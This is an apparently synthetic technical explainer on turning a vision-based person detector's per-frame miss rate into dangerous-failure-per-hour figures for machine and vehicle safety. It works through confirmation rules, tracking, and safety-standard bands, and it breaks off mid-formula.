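# Converting a person detector's per-frame miss rate into dangerous failures per hour

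## What do a miss rate and a dangerous failure rate each measure?

A person detector is a program, usually a trained neural network, that marks the people it finds in a camera image. It can trigger a car's emergency brake, or stop a factory robot arm when somebody walks up to it. Engineers call this a safety function, meaning that the machine goes into a safe state when a sensor detects a danger.

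Computer-vision researchers report a miss rate, which is the share of people or of pictures that a detector misses. Safety engineers measure dangerous failures per hour of operation, or per occasion when someone needs the safety function to act. A miss rate of 10% can't be compared directly with a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, because the first is measured per person or picture and the second per hour. The factor of 100,000 between the two numbers is therefore meaningless.

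### Scoring a detector on still images

A detector outputs rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Scoring the detector requires images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person, and a rule for deciding when a detector's box and an annotator's box refer to the same person. The usual rule relies on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) counts a person as found when a detected box has an IoU above 0.5 with that person's box and does not fit a neighbour better. A box of the right size can therefore be off to one side by almost a third of its width and still count. A robot cell could accept even less accurate boxes, since a badly placed box would stop the arm just as well.

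An annotated person with no matching box is a miss, and a box with no matching person is a false alarm. The miss rate follows:

miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + people found)

Benchmarks count people rather than images, and one street scene may contain dozens of people. For a machine, it is simpler to follow one person at a time. The *per-frame miss rate* is the share of images containing a person in which the detector fails to report that person. When only one person is in view, both ways of counting give the same miss rate.

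Every miss rate depends on a confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. Lowering the threshold recovers people the detector was unsure about but also lets in more false alarms. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors on CityPersons, a set of annotated city street scenes, and measured their misses among the 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 m, the distance in which an automatic emergency brake can stop a car from 30 km/h. With the threshold set to minimise misses in this group, the worst detector missed one person, or 0.29%. But the detectors also produced boxes unrelated to any pedestrian, which they call ghost detections. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image, or twelve per second at 25 images a second.

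Since a detector has a different miss rate at every threshold, researchers often compress the whole curve into a *log-average miss rate*. They pick nine thresholds at which the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, read off the miss rates m₁ to m₉, and take their geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) ÷ 9]

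The result is useful for ranking detectors but is a poor input to a safety calculation, because a machine uses one threshold at a time, not nine. Even the strictest of the nine points, one false alarm per hundred images, produces 900 false alarms an hour at 25 images a second. A machine builder would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses, or filter out false alarms with a confirmation rule that requires several detections before the machine acts.

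A miss rate depends as much on which people are counted as on the threshold. The standard benchmark figure for CityPersons covers only the "reasonable" subset, people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Of ten published detectors that Feifel and colleagues list, the best has a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on that subset and 32.6% on people who are less than 65% visible. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in miss rates that are not averaged. A large detector, YOLOv8x, trained on the German street scenes of the KITTI benchmark, missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians in the test images and 27% of the largely occluded (mostly hidden) ones.

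That detector's miss rate depends on how visible people are. If everyone who comes near a machine is in plain view, the figure to use is 3%. If three images in ten show somebody largely hidden behind a pallet or a colleague, and the rest show people in full view, the average rises to 0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 3%, or about 10%. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of detectors pre-trained on CityPersons, found that posture matters too. The miss rate was significantly higher for pedestrians standing with their legs together than for those in mid-stride, and higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the camera or turned away from it. Both findings apply to an operator who stands side-on at a conveyor.

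### Dangerous failures, per hour and per demand

Safety engineers consider the safety function as a whole. A *dangerous failure* leaves that function unable to act when somebody needs it. A Schneider Electric product manual describes this as the system failing in a hazardous manner and being unable to execute the function correctly. Many failures are not dangerous in this sense, such as a broken wire that stops the machine, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. A relay whose contacts have welded shut is more serious because the fault may go unnoticed until the machine needs to stop and doesn't.

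Engineers measure dangerous failures differently depending on how often the function has to act. Standards call each such occasion a demand. Here, a demand is an *approach*, in which a person comes toward the hazard. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* reproduces the dividing line in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. A function works in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the proof test, a periodic check for hidden faults. Otherwise, it works in high-demand or continuous mode. For low demand, as Intertek (2026) explains, the measure is *PFD*, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand arrives. For high and continuous demand, it is *PFH*, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Machinery documents often write this as PFH_D.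 Older texts call it a "probability" per hour, but it is a frequency, so the PFH values of sensor, controller and actuator add up to the PFH of the chain.

Both measures are divided into bands. IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), and *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) gives their limits for both modes. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems on machinery, has five *performance levels* (PL), from a to e, and the limits below follow the chart in Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024). A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one dangerous failure in a million hours.

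| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | PL, ISO 13849-1 | SIL, IEC 61508 | PFD for the same SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | no level above e | 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The PFD and PFH limits for the same SIL differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. With one demand every 10,000 hours, a PFD of 10⁻² gives the same accident frequency as a PFH of 10⁻⁶, as Analog Devices also notes. According to the company, a PFH of 10⁻⁶, the upper edge of PL d, means roughly one hazardous event in 100 years for one continuously running function.

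### Where the probability comes from

The calculations behind these bands start from hardware failures. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, treat PFD as a mean unavailability, the average share of time during which the function is unavailable because a fault is undetected or not yet repaired. In one of their cases, a single channel has dangerous faults at a constant rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Automatic diagnostics detect half of them immediately, and a proof test every half-year (4,383 hours) is meant to find the rest. If the test found every hidden fault, each would go undetected for half the interval on average, and the unavailability would be about 1.35 × 10⁻⁶ × 4,383 ÷ 2, or 0.003. But they assume the test misses a tenth of the hidden faults, which raises the figure to about 0.007 over the eight years of their calculation.

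Machinery engineers calculate PFH values from the same kind of inputs: the expected life of components, the share of faults that self-checks detect, and the chance that one cause disables both redundant channels. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop design whose detection part has a PFH_D of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its evaluation part has a PFH_D of 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, the sum of the published values for a processor, an input module and an output module. Both figures are below the lower limit of the PL e band, but engineers still rate such parts PL e.

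A person detector can fail even when all of those components work. Its camera and computer might have an excellent PFH while the program running on them misses a man crouching beside the robot. Carrone distinguishes random faults, such as wear in a contact, from systematic faults, which people introduce through specification and design. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and Carrone concludes that no method restricted to random failures can determine its reliability. For software, the SIL mainly sets how rigorous the development process must be. The current German handbook on ISO 13849, *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), also separates the two, placing systematic failures among the qualitative requirements, in a different chapter section from the calculation of failure frequency.

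Once training has ended, a detector's internal parameters stay fixed, and the same image gives the same output on the first day and ten years later. So where does a "probability" of missing somebody come from? Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, write the accuracy of a vision model in a way that makes the answer plain. Take all N images that the model could ever receive, and let pᵢ be 1 if the model gets image i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The true accuracy is then the average

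p̄ = (1/N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

and nothing in the formula is random until somebody draws an image. A per-frame miss rate of 0.1 means that a tenth of the images with a person in them are images on which this detector fails, every time. Chance enters through the scenes that the camera happens to meet.

The miss probability therefore changes with the scenes, even when the detector stays the same. Onyenweaku and colleagues ran a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street images from Lagos, and its mean average precision, a summary of detection quality between 0 and 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The camera and the annotation rules also differed, so geography explains only part of the drop. Within a single site, a camera filming someone walking records a series of very similar images, and a detector that misses the person in one may well miss them in the next.

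This does not rule out a per-hour figure. People turn up at irregular times, in varying clothes and postures, so each hour of operation is a sample of the scenes the site can produce, and an engineer can ask how often such an hour includes a person whom the detector misses for too long. The answer has the same unit as PFH and can be compared with the PL bands. However, it describes the detector and the site together, and the bands were designed for component failures, which last until somebody repairs them, whereas a miss can end as soon as the person moves.

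### An example cell

The example for the conversion is an imaginary robot cell. One camera watches the cell's open side at 25 frames a second, which is one frame every 40 milliseconds and 90,000 frames an hour. It covers 2.0 m of floor in front of the hazard. The per-frame miss rate is 0.1, close to the rate worked out above for a mixture of visible and hidden people. Someone walks toward the robot ten times an hour, far more often than the once-a-year limit for low demand, so PFH is the right measure.

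The miss rate is measured per frame and the PFH per hour, and converting one to the other takes two intermediate units, the detection window and the approach. The *detection window* is the time, and so the number of frames, in which a detection still leaves the robot room to stop before contact. It depends on the monitored floor, the person's walking speed and the robot's stopping time. A confirmation rule, such as "at least 3 detections in 10 frames", determines whether the detections within the window count as a person. If the rule is not met in time, the approach is a *missed approach*. Converting missed approaches to dangerous failures per hour requires the exposure, meaning how often and for how much of each hour people are within reach of the hazard.

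## How do misses in single frames become a missed person?

In the example cell, a detector that misses a person in one frame can still detect them in the next, 40 milliseconds later. Whether the robot stops in time depends on how many frames there are before the person is too close, and on how many detections the confirmation rule requires.

### Counting the frames in the detection window

The window opens when a person steps onto the monitored floor. It closes at the last moment when a stop signal would still halt the arm before contact, which gives:

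detection window = monitored distance ÷ approach speed − processing time − stopping time

Processing time lasts from when the camera takes a picture to when the robot receives the stop signal. The number of usable frames is the window multiplied by the frame rate, rounded down.

In the example cell, a person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses the 2.0 m of monitored floor in 1.25 s. If processing and stopping together take 0.85 s, the detector has a window of 0.40 s to find the person, or 10 frames at 25 frames a second. A person walking at 2.0 m/s crosses the floor in 1.0 s, which leaves a window of 0.15 s. This is 3.75 frame intervals, so the camera always captures three frames and sometimes a fourth. Walking 25% faster therefore shortens the window by more than 60%. Above about 2.35 m/s, the person reaches the robot before it has stopped, even if the detector finds them in the first frame.

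The example assumes both speeds. A real design would take its approach speed from the current (2024) edition of ISO 13855, the machinery standard for how far safeguards must be from a hazard.

Small changes to the cell matter because processing and stopping take the same time however fast the person walks. A worn brake that adds 0.1 s to the stopping time cuts the slower walker's 10 frames to 7. Extending the monitored floor to 2.5 m gives the faster walker 10 frames again. A camera running at 50 frames a second would double the frames in either window without lengthening it, which helps only if the detector can find the person in an extra frame after missing them in the others.

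### From frames to a decision

Suppose the confirmation rule requires at least k detections in the n frames of the window. If p is the per-frame miss rate, and each frame is a fresh trial that doesn't depend on the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of fewer than k detections:

P(missed approach) = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of n, and each term of the sum is the probability of exactly i detections.

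For "at least 3 detections in 10 frames" and a miss rate of 0.1, the sum has three terms. The probability of no detections is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of exactly one is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1⁹, or 9 × 10⁻⁹, and of exactly two is 45 × 0.9² × 0.1⁸, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. They add up to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from approaches with exactly two detections.

| Detections required | Missed approaches, 10-frame window (1.6 m/s) | Missed approaches, 3-frame window (2.0 m/s) |
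|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.028 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.27 |

A rule that looks very safe for the slower walker is unsafe for the faster one. With only three frames in the window, requiring three detections means requiring one in every frame, and the robot would fail to stop for more than a quarter of the people who approach at 2.0 m/s. An engineer therefore has to choose the rule for the fastest approach the cell must handle.

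Requiring a single detection gives the fewest missed approaches, but then every false alarm stops the robot. If the 900 false alarms an hour at the strictest benchmark threshold were independent, the rule of three in ten would reduce them to about three. The reduction would be smaller wherever the detector mistakes a fixed object, such as a coat on a hook, for a person, because that false alarm recurs frame after frame.

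The binomial formula assumes that the miss rate is the same in every frame, which is doubtful for a person who grows larger in the picture with every step. It also assumes that misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. The result depends mostly on this second assumption. At 50 frames a second, the slower walker would appear in 20 frames, and the calculated probability that the detector misses all of them would fall from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. That figure is not credible, because two pictures taken 20 ms apart are almost identical and the detector always gives the same output for the same picture.

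### A miss rate worked out from a safety target

Engineers can run the same calculation backwards, from a safety target to the highest miss rate they can accept. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft's emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches images of the ground from a forward-facing camera for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew.

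*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and gives its safety figures. Pilots also look for the signs, so a missing or false warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram showing which failures can cause an unwanted event, assigns a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the detector missing a sign. Assuming an average of two signs on a four-hour flight halves this to a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

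The detection window has the same structure as the one in the robot cell. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s (30 knots), the pilot takes 3 s to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 m/s², and the detector must find a sign from up to 85 m away. The aircraft covers 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking, which leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 s, for detection. The calculation uses 12 frames, which corresponds to about 10 frames per second.

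Pai applies the binomial formula to these 12 frames and requires at least six detections, in any order, to confirm a sign, so seven misses mean a missed sign. At a per-image miss rate of 0.124, the probability of a missed sign equals the target. He sets the limit lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. Requiring seven detections would lower the limit to about 0.087, and requiring only five would raise it to 0.177. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which Pai concedes makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

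Pai's limit is stricter than the one in the earlier study. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, a formula for counting rare events, to get a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections required. But the Poisson formula allows for more than 12 misses in 12 frames, which is impossible. For the same two values, the binomial formula gives a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. Pai also corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, but a warning can also fail to appear while all the equipment is working.

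A test can only estimate the miss rate, so Pai also calculates how many images it needs. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an average over independent samples is likely to differ from the true value. A test needs at least 26,393 images to keep the error below 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with 99.9% probability. The images have to be independent, so 12 frames of the same sign don't count as 12 images.

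Pai admits that the frames in his own formula aren't independent either. They come from one camera moving through one scene, so the network's hits and misses are correlated too. He replies that the formula is only for setting the requirements, and that anyone verifying a finished system has to use real, correlated image sequences rather than the binomial formula. He adds that random failures lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong, and concludes that the requirements are the minimum needed.

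The reply is right about the target itself. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation means the same thing however the misses are distributed, and counting missed signs over enough real approaches would show whether a system meets it.

A limit of 0.1 on the per-image miss rate doesn't ensure that the detector meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for missed signs. Suppose one sign in ten at an airport has faded so badly that the detector misses it in all 12 frames, while it finds the other nine in every frame. The per-image miss rate is exactly 0.1, so the detector passes, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. No confirmation rule would help, because a faded sign produces no detections to count. More test images wouldn't help either, since even a perfect measurement would put the miss rate at 0.1.

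An even worse case is possible. Seven misses are enough to lose a sign, so a detector that missed 17% of signs in exactly seven frames each, and made no other misses, would also have a miss rate of 0.1. At the other extreme, a detector that missed every tenth frame would miss at most two of any 12 consecutive frames and would confirm every sign. A per-image miss rate of 0.1 is therefore compatible with losing anywhere from none to 17% of the signs, and assuming independence gives only one value in that range. A detector should meet Pai's minimal requirements, but meeting the per-image limit doesn't show that the system meets its target.

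### What a tracker adds and what it costs

Counting detections over 12 frames doesn't check that they all belong to the same object. Pai distinguishes his rule from true tracking for a similar reason. A tracker is a program that links boxes from successive frames when they probably show the same person or object, and the resulting record is called a track. The tracker estimates where the person is going, often with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from past movement and corrects the prediction with each new detection.

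The main benefit of tracking is that a track survives short gaps. If the detector misses the person in one frame, the tracker fills in the predicted position, so the robot can still react to the person. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes the usual "keep alive" rule, under which the track ends only after a set number of consecutive frames without a detection. A single detection resets the count.

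Starting a track takes time. If every box started one, every false alarm would create a phantom person, so designers usually require several matching detections first. This is a confirmation rule, and it uses up frames from the same detection window. At 25 frames a second, three detections in a row take 0.12 s, almost a third of the slower walker's 0.40 s and most of the faster walker's 0.15 s. There is no track to extend until the detector has found the person, so for someone who has just walked into the camera's view, a tracker is no better at bridging the first misses than a simple count. A camera that covers more floor than the 2.0 m used in the calculation would help, since the tracker could then pick people up before the window opens.

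Losing a track can be dangerous even after the robot has stopped. At 25 frames a second, a tracker that drops a person after nine missed frames does so in 0.36 s. Someone kneeling motionless in the cell to clear a jam could be lost in that time. If the robot restarts automatically whenever the floor appears empty, it would then start moving next to them. A longer memory makes this less likely, but it also keeps the robot stopped for longer after people have left. A restart button outside the cell avoids the problem, provided that whoever presses it first checks that the cell is empty.

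A tracker can't bridge a gap whose cause persists, and some persistent causes are hardware faults. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, simulated memory faults in computers running object detectors. A brief fault that flips one bit can wipe out most of the detections in one image, but a tracker may bridge that gap. A bit permanently stuck at 1 affects every image that follows. In a street sequence of 126 images, one stuck bit made the detector miss up to 64% of the objects it would otherwise have found, and keep missing them from frame to frame. The PFH calculation for the computer would cover such a fault only if the self-checks detect it or the calculation counts it as dangerous.

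### The stopped car

Tracking turns the question from how many frames the detector misses into which sequences of misses cause harm. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way to answer it for self-driving cars. They start from the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and note that earlier ones failed to connect a detector's test results to the car's crash rate. For each dangerous driving scenario, they work out which patterns of misses could cause a crash, and then multiply three quantities:

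crash probability = P(scenario) × P(harmful pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given the pattern)

Salay and colleagues consider a car driving at 40 km/h toward a stopped car. Its detector processes data from a lidar, a laser scanner, ten times a second. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker loses the stopped car, and the moving car stops braking and accelerates. Using the car's physics and simulations, they found that in the worst case, when braking stops 19.65 m from the stopped car, 0.48 s without braking is enough to make a crash unavoidable. That rounds up to five frames, so a crash takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. Comfortable braking from 40 km/h takes up to 55 frames. To be cautious, they count every approach with at least 14 misses among 55 frames as a crash, whether or not the misses are consecutive.

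In lidar scans from the KITTI benchmark, the detector missed a car directly ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses the upper limits of the 99% confidence intervals, 6.7% and 11.0%. With these miss rates, the binomial formula puts the probability of 14 or more misses at 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for an ordinary scene and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for a crowded one. A miss rate 1.6 times as high therefore makes the probability about 180 times as high.

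Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the two probabilities add up to about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of that sum, although only about 4% of scenes are crowded and the detector did slightly better in them. Their share is so large because the sample contains only 67 crowded frames. Collecting more of these frames might lower the estimate a great deal, even with no change to the detector.

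Counting any 14 misses, even scattered ones, also greatly overestimates the risk if frames are independent. The tracker would bridge most scattered misses, and the shortest sequence that causes a crash is an unbroken run of 14. With independent frames and a miss rate of 6.7%, the probability of such a run somewhere in 55 frames is about 10⁻¹⁵, ten billion times lower than the bound. Independent misses would almost never make this tracker lose a car, so nearly all of the real danger comes from misses that are not independent.

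Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat misses in different frames as independent for typical cars, but expect that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They think the right formula depends on the cause of the error. Rain or snow may cause location errors that vary from frame to frame, while a reflective surface causes errors that recur as long as it is in view. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars but don't calculate the one for unusual cars. If one stopped car in a thousand were so unusual that the detector missed it throughout the approach, those cars alone would give a crash probability of 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the combined bound.

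Czarnecki and Kuwajima later checked this kind of reasoning on complete self-driving software in a detailed simulator. A simplified model predicted that the car could safely miss a stopped vehicle for seven frames from the start of the approach. If the software had already detected the vehicle, the tracker's nine frames of memory raised this limit to 16. In the simulator, they then removed the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames at the most dangerous moment predicted by the model, and ran each case 100 times. There were no collisions after 23 misses, but there were collisions in 17% of runs after 24 and in all runs after 27. The model's limit was too low, mainly because the real software accelerated less than the modeled car after losing the vehicle.

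Only four frames separate no collisions from certain collisions, so it is reasonable to treat an approach as either missed or not. The severity of a crash still depends on how long the misses last. In another example by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If the car fails to brake for a total of less than 1.97 s, it doesn't hit the vehicle, but a total of more than 3.57 s can lead to an impact in the most severe injury class.

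*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the stopped-car scenario, including the nine and five missed frames, with a camera-based detector. The detector's frame-level error rate is 0.23 after excluding conditions in which it is unreliable. The paper skips the step from frames to sequences and multiplies this rate directly by the probability of the scenario, without working out how likely 14 misses are. In effect, this counts every missed frame as a missed car, as if each miss lasted for the entire approach. Using the formula for 14 scattered misses in 55 frames would not lower the estimate, since it gives a probability of about 0.4 at a miss rate of 0.23.

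Both studies assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 m, so that 0.22% of frames come at the end of such an approach. With this factor, Salay and colleagues calculate a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or about one crash in 126 hours of driving at 36,000 frames an hour. Salvi and colleagues calculate 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at the same frame rate.

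## How do missed approaches become dangerous failures per hour?

An engineer turns a probability per approach into a rate per hour by multiplying it by the number of approaches in an hour:

dangerous failures per hour = approaches per hour × P(missed approach)

In the example cell, ten people an hour walk toward the robot. If they all walk at 1.6 m/s and misses in different frames are independent, a rule that needs one detection gives 10 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻⁹, dangerous failures per hour, which is lower than even PL e requires. A rule that needs three detections gives 10 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, per hour, which is only PL b.

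People walk at different speeds, so a realistic calculation multiplies the approach rate by the probability of missing the person for each kind of approach, then adds the results. Suppose one person in a thousand walks at 2.0 m/s, which leaves three frames in the detection window instead of ten. At ten approaches an hour, someone approaches at that speed once every 100 hours on average.

| Detections required | Dangerous failures per hour, everyone at 1.6 m/s | Dangerous failures per hour, one person in 1,000 at 2.0 m/s |
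|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |

The few fast walkers cause almost all the failures. When the rule requires three detections, the robot fails to stop for somebody about once every 370 hours, even though the rule works well for 999 people in a thousand.

### The limit for a single approach

Engineers can also work backwards from the PL d limit of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At ten approaches an hour, that allows fewer than one missed approach in ten million. If frames are independent and the window is ten frames long, the detector could miss the person in up to 20% of frames if one detection is enough, 13% if the rule needs two, and 8.4% if it needs three. These limits have the same weakness as Pai's limit for airport signs, because a detector can meet them and still miss one particular person in every frame.

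The detector can't use the whole limit either. SICK's *Changes to IEC 61496 and their consequences for using electro-sensitive protective devices* (2015), a white paper from a sensor manufacturer, advises keeping a sensor's PFH below the limit for its level because the other parts of the safety chain also contribute to the total. If the camera, computer and robot brakes together have a PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the misses may add only 7 × 10⁻⁷, or one missed approach in about 14 million.

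The limit per approach is much looser in an area that people rarely enter. If a maintenance worker goes behind the robot once a year, SIL 2, the equivalent of PL d, allows a PFD of up to 10⁻², or one missed approach in a hundred. The cell has 100,000 times as many approaches in a year of 10,000 hours, so the share it is allowed to miss is 100,000 times smaller.

Machine builders rarely use PFD. *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63394, 2023), a set of guidelines from the International Electrotechnical Commission, leaves out low-demand mode. It covers "rarely activated" functions, which engineers design for high demand although people seldom trigger them. For the maintenance worker, choosing PFD or PFH makes no difference, since a PFH limit of 10⁻⁶ also allows one miss in a hundred.

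### Why a detector's PFH depends on the number of visitors

The PFH of a relay doesn't depend on how many people approach the machine. Once its contacts have welded shut, the next person to approach is in danger, whether they arrive after a minute or an hour. As long as people come often, accidents are about as frequent as welded contacts. In a note on safety functions in the process industry, the Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF accordingly find that the demand rate doesn't change the PFH that a function must achieve.

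A detector that misses one person may well find the next, so each approach is a new chance to fail, and doubling the approaches per hour doubles the dangerous failures per hour. A manufacturer can print a relay's PFH on a data sheet, but a detector's PFH is meaningless without the number of approaches per hour it is based on.

*Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) distinguishes failures per demand from failures per unit of time and recommends choosing between them case by case. Sensor failures are usually counted per unit of time because sensors are always active. This suits a failure of the camera's electronics. A missed person should be counted per demand, even though the camera runs continuously, because the detector can miss someone only when someone is on the floor.

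An engineer also has to decide which approaches to count. For deciding between low and high demand, IEC's guidelines allow engineers to count only events in which somebody would be harmed without the safety function. If eight of the ten people who approach each hour would have stopped short of the robot anyway, the count falls to two an hour, and the calculated rate of dangerous failures falls to a fifth of its earlier value. This relies on the strong assumption that those eight people would stop even when the detector had missed them.

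### The calculation in the sensor standard

Engineers can use general standards such as ISO 13849 to calculate hardware failures, but these standards are little help in judging whether a sensor can detect a person in poor conditions. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the technical specification IEC TS 62998-1, is meant to fill this gap for sensors that protect people. It defines a "failure to danger" as one that leaves the function unable to act within its stated response time. A detection that comes too late is therefore a failure, as it is when counting missed approaches.

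The specification has six performance classes, A to F, which correspond to the established levels of safety performance. It sets a minimum probability, for each class, that a sensor's measurement or decision is right. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, give the formula:

P > 1 − L/D

L is the upper PFH limit and D is the demand rate. This formula is the basic relation solved for the probability of a correct result. For the example cell, L is 10⁻⁶ and D is 10, so the probability of a wrong result must be below 10⁻⁷. That probability applies to the whole approach, and a per-frame miss rate can't replace it.

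Morikawa and Matsubara list the minimum probabilities but not the demand rates behind them. Dividing each PFH limit by the permitted probability of error gives these rates. Morikawa and Matsubara state only that SIL 3 corresponds to class E, so the order of the other classes in the table is an assumption.

| Class | Permitted probability of error | Assumed level and its PFH limit | Implied demand rate |
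|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | PL a, 10⁻⁴ | once a day |
| B | 10⁻⁵ | PL b, 10⁻⁵ | once an hour |
| C | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | once an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, 10⁻⁶ | four times an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e, 10⁻⁷ | four times an hour |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ | four times an hour |

Such round rates suggest that the assumed order is right. They also mean that the classes don't fit every site. In the example cell, ten people an hour approach the robot instead of four, so a class D sensor that only just meets its requirement would produce 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL c rather than PL d.

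Morikawa and Matsubara apply the formula to a trained program that measures distance. If its errors followed a normal distribution, the machine would have to allow for errors of about 5.2 standard deviations in either direction for class D and 5.6 for class E. These figures are close only because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare, and trained programs can make them far more often.

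The formula is one of five ways Morikawa and Matsubara propose to fit machine learning into safety standards. They believe these standards don't currently accept a component designed with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirement, so a specification that permits one is useful to them. This method ties for best in their rough scoring of cost and difficulty. But they note that the specification isn't widely known, and they want each industry to discuss whether it applies to machine learning.

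IEC is turning the specification into a full international standard. National committees voted on IEC's draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), until 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027. The 2019 specification applies only where standards for particular kinds of sensor are missing or incomplete. The draft drops this condition and applies whenever sensors protect people.

IEC lists six main technical changes in the draft, none of which concerns the conversion from PFH to a probability of error. The draft adds requirements on radiation from sensors and on security vulnerabilities, and a "practical use" option for choosing the performance class. It clarifies how other objects in the scene affect detection and how the standard relates to other standards, and it extends the rules on models beyond design to installation, operation and maintenance. It keeps a table of minimum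 probabilities "at high demand rate" and separate limits for loss of detection caused by the environment.

For a person detector, the draft's new reference to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) may matter more. This document is Part 3 of the same series and covers sensor technologies and algorithms. It has separate flowcharts for algorithms based on requirements and algorithms based on training data, so trained detectors clearly fall within the series.

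### A PFH for a camera-guided robot

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) calculates a PFH_D for a robot arm that works near a person. The system uses two camera views to estimate the positions of 13 of the person's joints, predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 s, and draws a sphere around each predicted position.

A controller called SARA shield checks the robot's next movement against these spheres every 4 ms. The robot may carry out the movement only if it could still stop afterwards without entering the space the person might occupy. If the check fails, the robot follows the last safe plan, which ends in a stop.

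The spheres have to be large enough to contain the real joints. Thumm and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method that sets the size of a safety margin from errors on recordings kept back for this purpose. They chose spheres that contained 99.99% of the joint positions in these recordings. A *prediction failure* occurs when a joint lies outside its sphere. It becomes a dangerous failure only if the robot touches the person after the controller has judged the movement safe. This gives the formula:

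PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

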